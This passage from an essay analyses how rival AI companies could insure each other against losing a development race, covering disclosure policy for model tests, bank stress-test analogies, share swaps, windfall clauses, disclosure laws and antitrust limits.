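An early deal becomes harder to keep as the likely winner becomes clearer. In the log-utility model, an even split holds after a 90% signal without a penalty for leaving, because leaving is worth only 3,981 units to the favoured side, less than its 5,000-unit share. After a 99% signal, leaving is worth 9,120 units, so the penalty must be worth at least 4,120, and once the race is over it must be worth 5,000. The deal therefore needs the strongest enforcement after the race, when the winner is best able to resist it.

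The two sides also have to believe that neither has already tested, but a company can hardly prove to an inspector that it hasn't run a test. A rule against testing would also be dangerous, because tests can reveal hazards in time to fix them.

A crude deal signed quickly may therefore be better than a careful one signed later. Suppose the only deal the rivals can reach today is that the winner will hand over 10%. With logarithmic utility, that deal is worth about 3,000 units to each of them. If they wait for a 99% signal and then split the surplus equally, their prospects are worth only about 2,050. With square-root utility, the crude deal is worth about 4,000 units and waiting about 3,000. If they wait for a 90% signal instead, waiting is better than the crude deal with logarithmic utility and about as good with square-root utility.

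The rivals can also sign the crude deal and keep negotiating. If the talks fail, they still have the 10%.

Even limited deals between AI companies can stall. OpenAI and Anthropic came close to an agreement to test each other's models, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the companies dropped the deal after it had reached the contracts stage. The agreement would have reduced adverse selection by showing each company what the other knew. But it would also have shown both who was ahead, so they would have done better to sign any risk-sharing deal before testing.

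### Blurring the news or delaying it

If a test has to come before the rivals sign an agreement, its publisher can reveal less about how they rank. In the log-utility model with equal bargaining, each rival loses very little, about 25 units, from news that moves the odds only to 75–25.

Rivals should prefer a publisher that always blurs its results to one that often stays silent but otherwise publishes precise results. Suppose the publisher has a 99% accurate test. It could publish a blurred result every time, so that readers identify the winner correctly in three cases out of four. Or it could flip a coin and publish the precise result half the time, staying silent otherwise. Readers who guessed when they heard nothing would also be right about three-quarters of the time. But each side loses about 1,800 units under the coin-flip policy, because half the time the rivals have to negotiate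 after nearly conclusive news.

Reducing a test's accuracy from 99% to 75% by adding random errors would mean naming the wrong side a quarter of the time. No public body could do that and stay credible for long, even if it announced the error rate. Wide score bands are easier to defend. A publisher might say only that two models are in the same band. However, a model that just crosses into a higher band will look further ahead than it is. The publisher also has to consider how much its reports reveal together, since several vague results can add up to a precise one.

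A testing body could also limit what scores reveal by publishing them a year late, while still issuing hazard warnings immediately. If leads halve every three months, as in the earlier example, year-old scores reveal little about who will win. Delay wouldn't work if leads grow, as they might when AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, because old scores would still indicate the likely winner even though they understated the current lead.

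These methods can protect a deal from public news but not from adverse selection, because none of them hides a company's own score from that company.

### What bank regulators have learned

Bank regulators face a similar problem when they decide how much to publish from stress tests, which check whether banks could survive a crisis. *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2017) works out the best policy in a simple model. If a bank's funds fall below a critical level, it suffers a loss, for example because its depositors run. The bank can protect itself by selling a risky asset at a price that reflects what buyers know.

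For example, suppose the critical level is 1 and there are four equally common kinds of bank, but no bank knows its own strength. In normal times, their assets are worth 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3. In bad times, they are worth 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.3. We ignore later shocks. The table shows how many kinds of bank reach the critical level.

| What the regulator publishes | Normal times | Bad times |
| --- | --- | --- |
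| Nothing | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Every bank's value | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| A high or low score | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

In normal times, the average asset is worth 1, so if the regulator publishes nothing, every bank can sell at that price and be safe. Full disclosure leaves the two weaker kinds of bank exposed, which is the Hirshleifer effect.

In bad times, the average asset is worth only 0.875, so selling at that price saves no bank. The regulator can give the weakest kind of asset a low score and the other three a high one. The high-scoring assets are worth exactly 1 on average, so the banks holding them can all sell and be safe. In normal times, the regulator can give every asset a high score.

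This becomes harder if banks know their own strength. A bank with an asset worth 1.3 won't sell it for 1 unless later shocks could hurt it badly. Goldstein and Leitner find that the regulator may then need several scores, so that strong banks get a better price, and that it should generally disclose more than if banks lacked this knowledge. If the regulator can't assign scores at random and has to leave stronger banks better off than weaker ones, full disclosure is sometimes the only optimal policy.

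A strong bank also has little reason to care that announcing its strength exposes weak banks. Goldstein and Leitner show that restricting what firms reveal can be best for society. An AI regulator that published only vague scores would have the same difficulty protecting weaker companies if the leading company could publish its exact results.

In practice, regulators have mixed openness with secrecy. During the 2008 financial crisis and its aftermath, the US Federal Reserve revealed the results of its stress tests but not which banks had borrowed from its special lending facilities. It is hard to tell how much the disclosure helped, because the government also guaranteed in 2009 that capital would be available to banks that couldn't raise it privately.

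### Reporting danger without reporting rank

An AI testing body could receive companies' full results in confidence and publish only whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. That would warn the public without publishing a ranking.

A threshold can still reveal which company is ahead. If two companies each have an independent 50% chance of crossing it, exactly one will cross it half the time, and everyone then knows which model is more capable on that test. If each has a 10% chance, this happens 18% of the time. A high threshold therefore reveals rank less often, but it also misses more of the danger.

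The body could instead announce that at least one model has crossed the threshold, without naming it, and then deal privately with the company concerned. The announcement would contain almost only stakes information. But customers might need to know which model is dangerous, and competitors could guess which one it is from a sudden delay to a product launch.

Companies will also try to do well on the test without making their models safer. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, which solved ten of ten older problems from a programming contest site but none of ten recent ones. It had probably seen the old ones in training. They recommend keeping the questions secret but publishing what the test measures and the evidence that it works.

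Keeping test questions secret doesn't protect insurance if the results are published. The US standards agency NIST keeps its face-recognition test data secret, often even after a test is over, which prevents cheating. But it also publishes leaderboards, which clearly show how the entrants rank. To protect sharing deals, a testing body would have to keep the detailed results secret too. It would also have to guard its questions carefully, because testing a model through a company's servers sends the questions to that company.

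If companies know too little about a test, they may avoid useful work for fear of failing. Leitner and Williams study this trade-off for banks in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*. Banks game the test if the regulator reveals its testing model, but they may invest too little in assets that society needs if the model stays secret. Making the test easier can solve the underinvestment, but some disclosure may still be best, for example if banks have a strong appetite for risk. An AI company that didn't know where the threshold for biological danger lay might likewise hold back a tool that would help researchers find new drugs.

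### What companies have to disclose

Two laws already separate public reports from confidential ones, although legislators were not trying to protect sharing deals. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and, when they release a new frontier model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law exempts these reports and summaries from public-records requests.

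The European Union's AI Act requires companies to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model meets the criteria for systemic risk. The act presumes that a model meets them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk. The list does not show which model is the most capable.

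Neither law makes companies publish a ranking. Rivals learn far more about rank from benchmarks, leaks and voluntary announcements than from the disclosures these laws require. California's definition of a frontier model also starts at 10²⁶ training operations. Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used fewer, so the law's duties for frontier models may not cover some of the most capable models.

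### Owning part of a rival

Companies could also insure each other by swapping shares. Suppose two evenly matched companies each give the other 10% of their stock, with the payoffs of the log-utility model. The winner ends up with about 9,000 units and the loser with about 1,000. The payoffs are the same as if the winner had promised to hand over 10%, but the shares have already changed hands when the news arrives, so the leader can't decline to sign.

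The companies have to make the swap before share prices reflect who is ahead. At even odds, their shares are worth the same, so they can swap equal stakes without either paying the other. If a signal raises one company's chance of winning to 90%, investors who don't mind risk would value it at about nine times as much as the laggard. The laggard would then have to give up about 90% of itself to get 10% of the leader. At 99%, the whole laggard would be worth about 1% of the leader.

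Shareholders need protection too. A winning company could issue new shares to dilute its rival's stake, move its best technology into another company, or never pay dividends. The laggard could also sell its stake too soon, perhaps to pay for more computing power, and lose its insurance. A contract could forbid all of this, but courts would have to enforce it against what might be the most powerful company in the world.

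Google has a partial version of this insurance. It has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic while developing competing models, so it would gain something if Anthropic won. But the investment doesn't give Anthropic a share of Google's profits if Google wins.

Governments could let their sovereign wealth funds buy shares in each other's AI companies. Those shares would give each country some of its rivals' AI profits, but would not offset the military advantage that a government may fear most.

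### Pledges made before anyone is rich

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon et al., 2020) proposes that AI companies sign a binding promise to donate part of their profits if those profits are extremely large. The threshold might be 1% of the world's economic output, or more than $1 trillion a year. A company that never earns that much would owe little or nothing.

The pledge is cheap when a company signs it because such profits are unlikely. If a company has a 1% chance of eventually owing $100 billion, the pledge costs it $1 billion on average. O'Keefe and colleagues use this to argue that US corporate law permits the pledge, even though directors have to act in their company's interests. The argument gets weaker as a company pulls ahead. At a 50% chance, the same pledge costs $50 billion, and shareholders have much better reason to object.

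Money from the clause would go to good causes, not to losing companies, so it insures a rival only to the extent that the rival values those causes. The clause could become a sharing deal if part of the money went to the losing companies.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a windfall clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, in which the team with the higher score always wins. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. Since the winner has to give away part of the prize, firms have less reason to cut corners to win it.

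Suppose the firms know each other's capabilities, and that without a clause the leader would take enough care to have a 50% chance of avoiding disaster. Suppose also that firms consider donating the prize 40% as bad as a disaster. If both pledge 62.5% of the prize, the leader can take every precaution, and its expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If they pledge the whole prize, its expected payoff is 0.6. A leader that has already pledged everything will therefore want to weaken the terms, but it would still rather keep the clause than have none.

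Bova and colleagues find that knowing everyone's capabilities often makes it easier to agree on a clause, and conclude that firms would rarely want to withdraw from one they had signed early. This doesn't contradict Hirshleifer, because the firms in their model don't care about risk as such. They gain because the clause prevents a disaster, and they gain more when the race is close.

The conclusion is also too optimistic. A leader far enough ahead takes every precaution anyway, so it gains nothing from the clause and loses whatever it pledged. This happens in about 56% of races in the paper's typical example. If firms had pledged everything and considered donations 40% as bad as a disaster, the leader would prefer no clause in about 72% of races. News that the race is close strengthens the pledge, but a leader that learns it is far ahead no longer has a reason to keep it.

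AI companies have started making milder pledges. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes Anthropic's plan to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund if stockholders approve. Together with earlier commitments, this would dedicate about 20% of its shares to what the company calls the public good. OpenAI has proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI-driven growth and could pay the returns directly to people.

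Anthropic's plan also has something like a windfall clause. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026), the board could give the fund another 2% of shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a base level. But the board would be free to refuse once the shares are worth more. One accounting professor told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that the announcement was more an intention than an act.

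These plans would share wealth with the public, not with competitors. Apart from one-way investments such as Google's stake in Anthropic, no AI company or government is known to have agreed with a rival on how to divide the gains regardless of who wins.

### What competition law allows

Two companies that pooled all their profits and split them evenly could look very much like a cartel. Neither would gain by winning a customer from the other, and both would do better to raise prices together. A deal that applied only above the Windfall Clause's threshold would barely affect ordinary competition until one company was earning more than $1 trillion a year. That should make it easier to defend, but no court is known to have ruled on one.

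In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Yildirim, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" such cooperation. Within days, four consumers sued the three companies and SpaceXAI, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow AI development. The suit claims that this could harm paying subscribers (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

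Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said his company wouldn't wait for one. Executives who publicly proposed to share profits would risk a similar suit.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked competition-law experts whether companies need an exemption to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety reasons. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would help. Some suggested that companies ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department gives its view of a plan before they carry it out. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination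 Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes allow more joint safety work than the debate suggests.

Profit sharing would be harder to justify than joint safety work. One of the Chamber's experts warned that a Supreme Court decision may prevent courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. Another pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Insurance against losing the race benefits the companies themselves, so a judge might have even less sympathy for it. Companies could ask for a review letter before they sign, but if the authorities took a year to answer, the rivals might know who was ahead by then.
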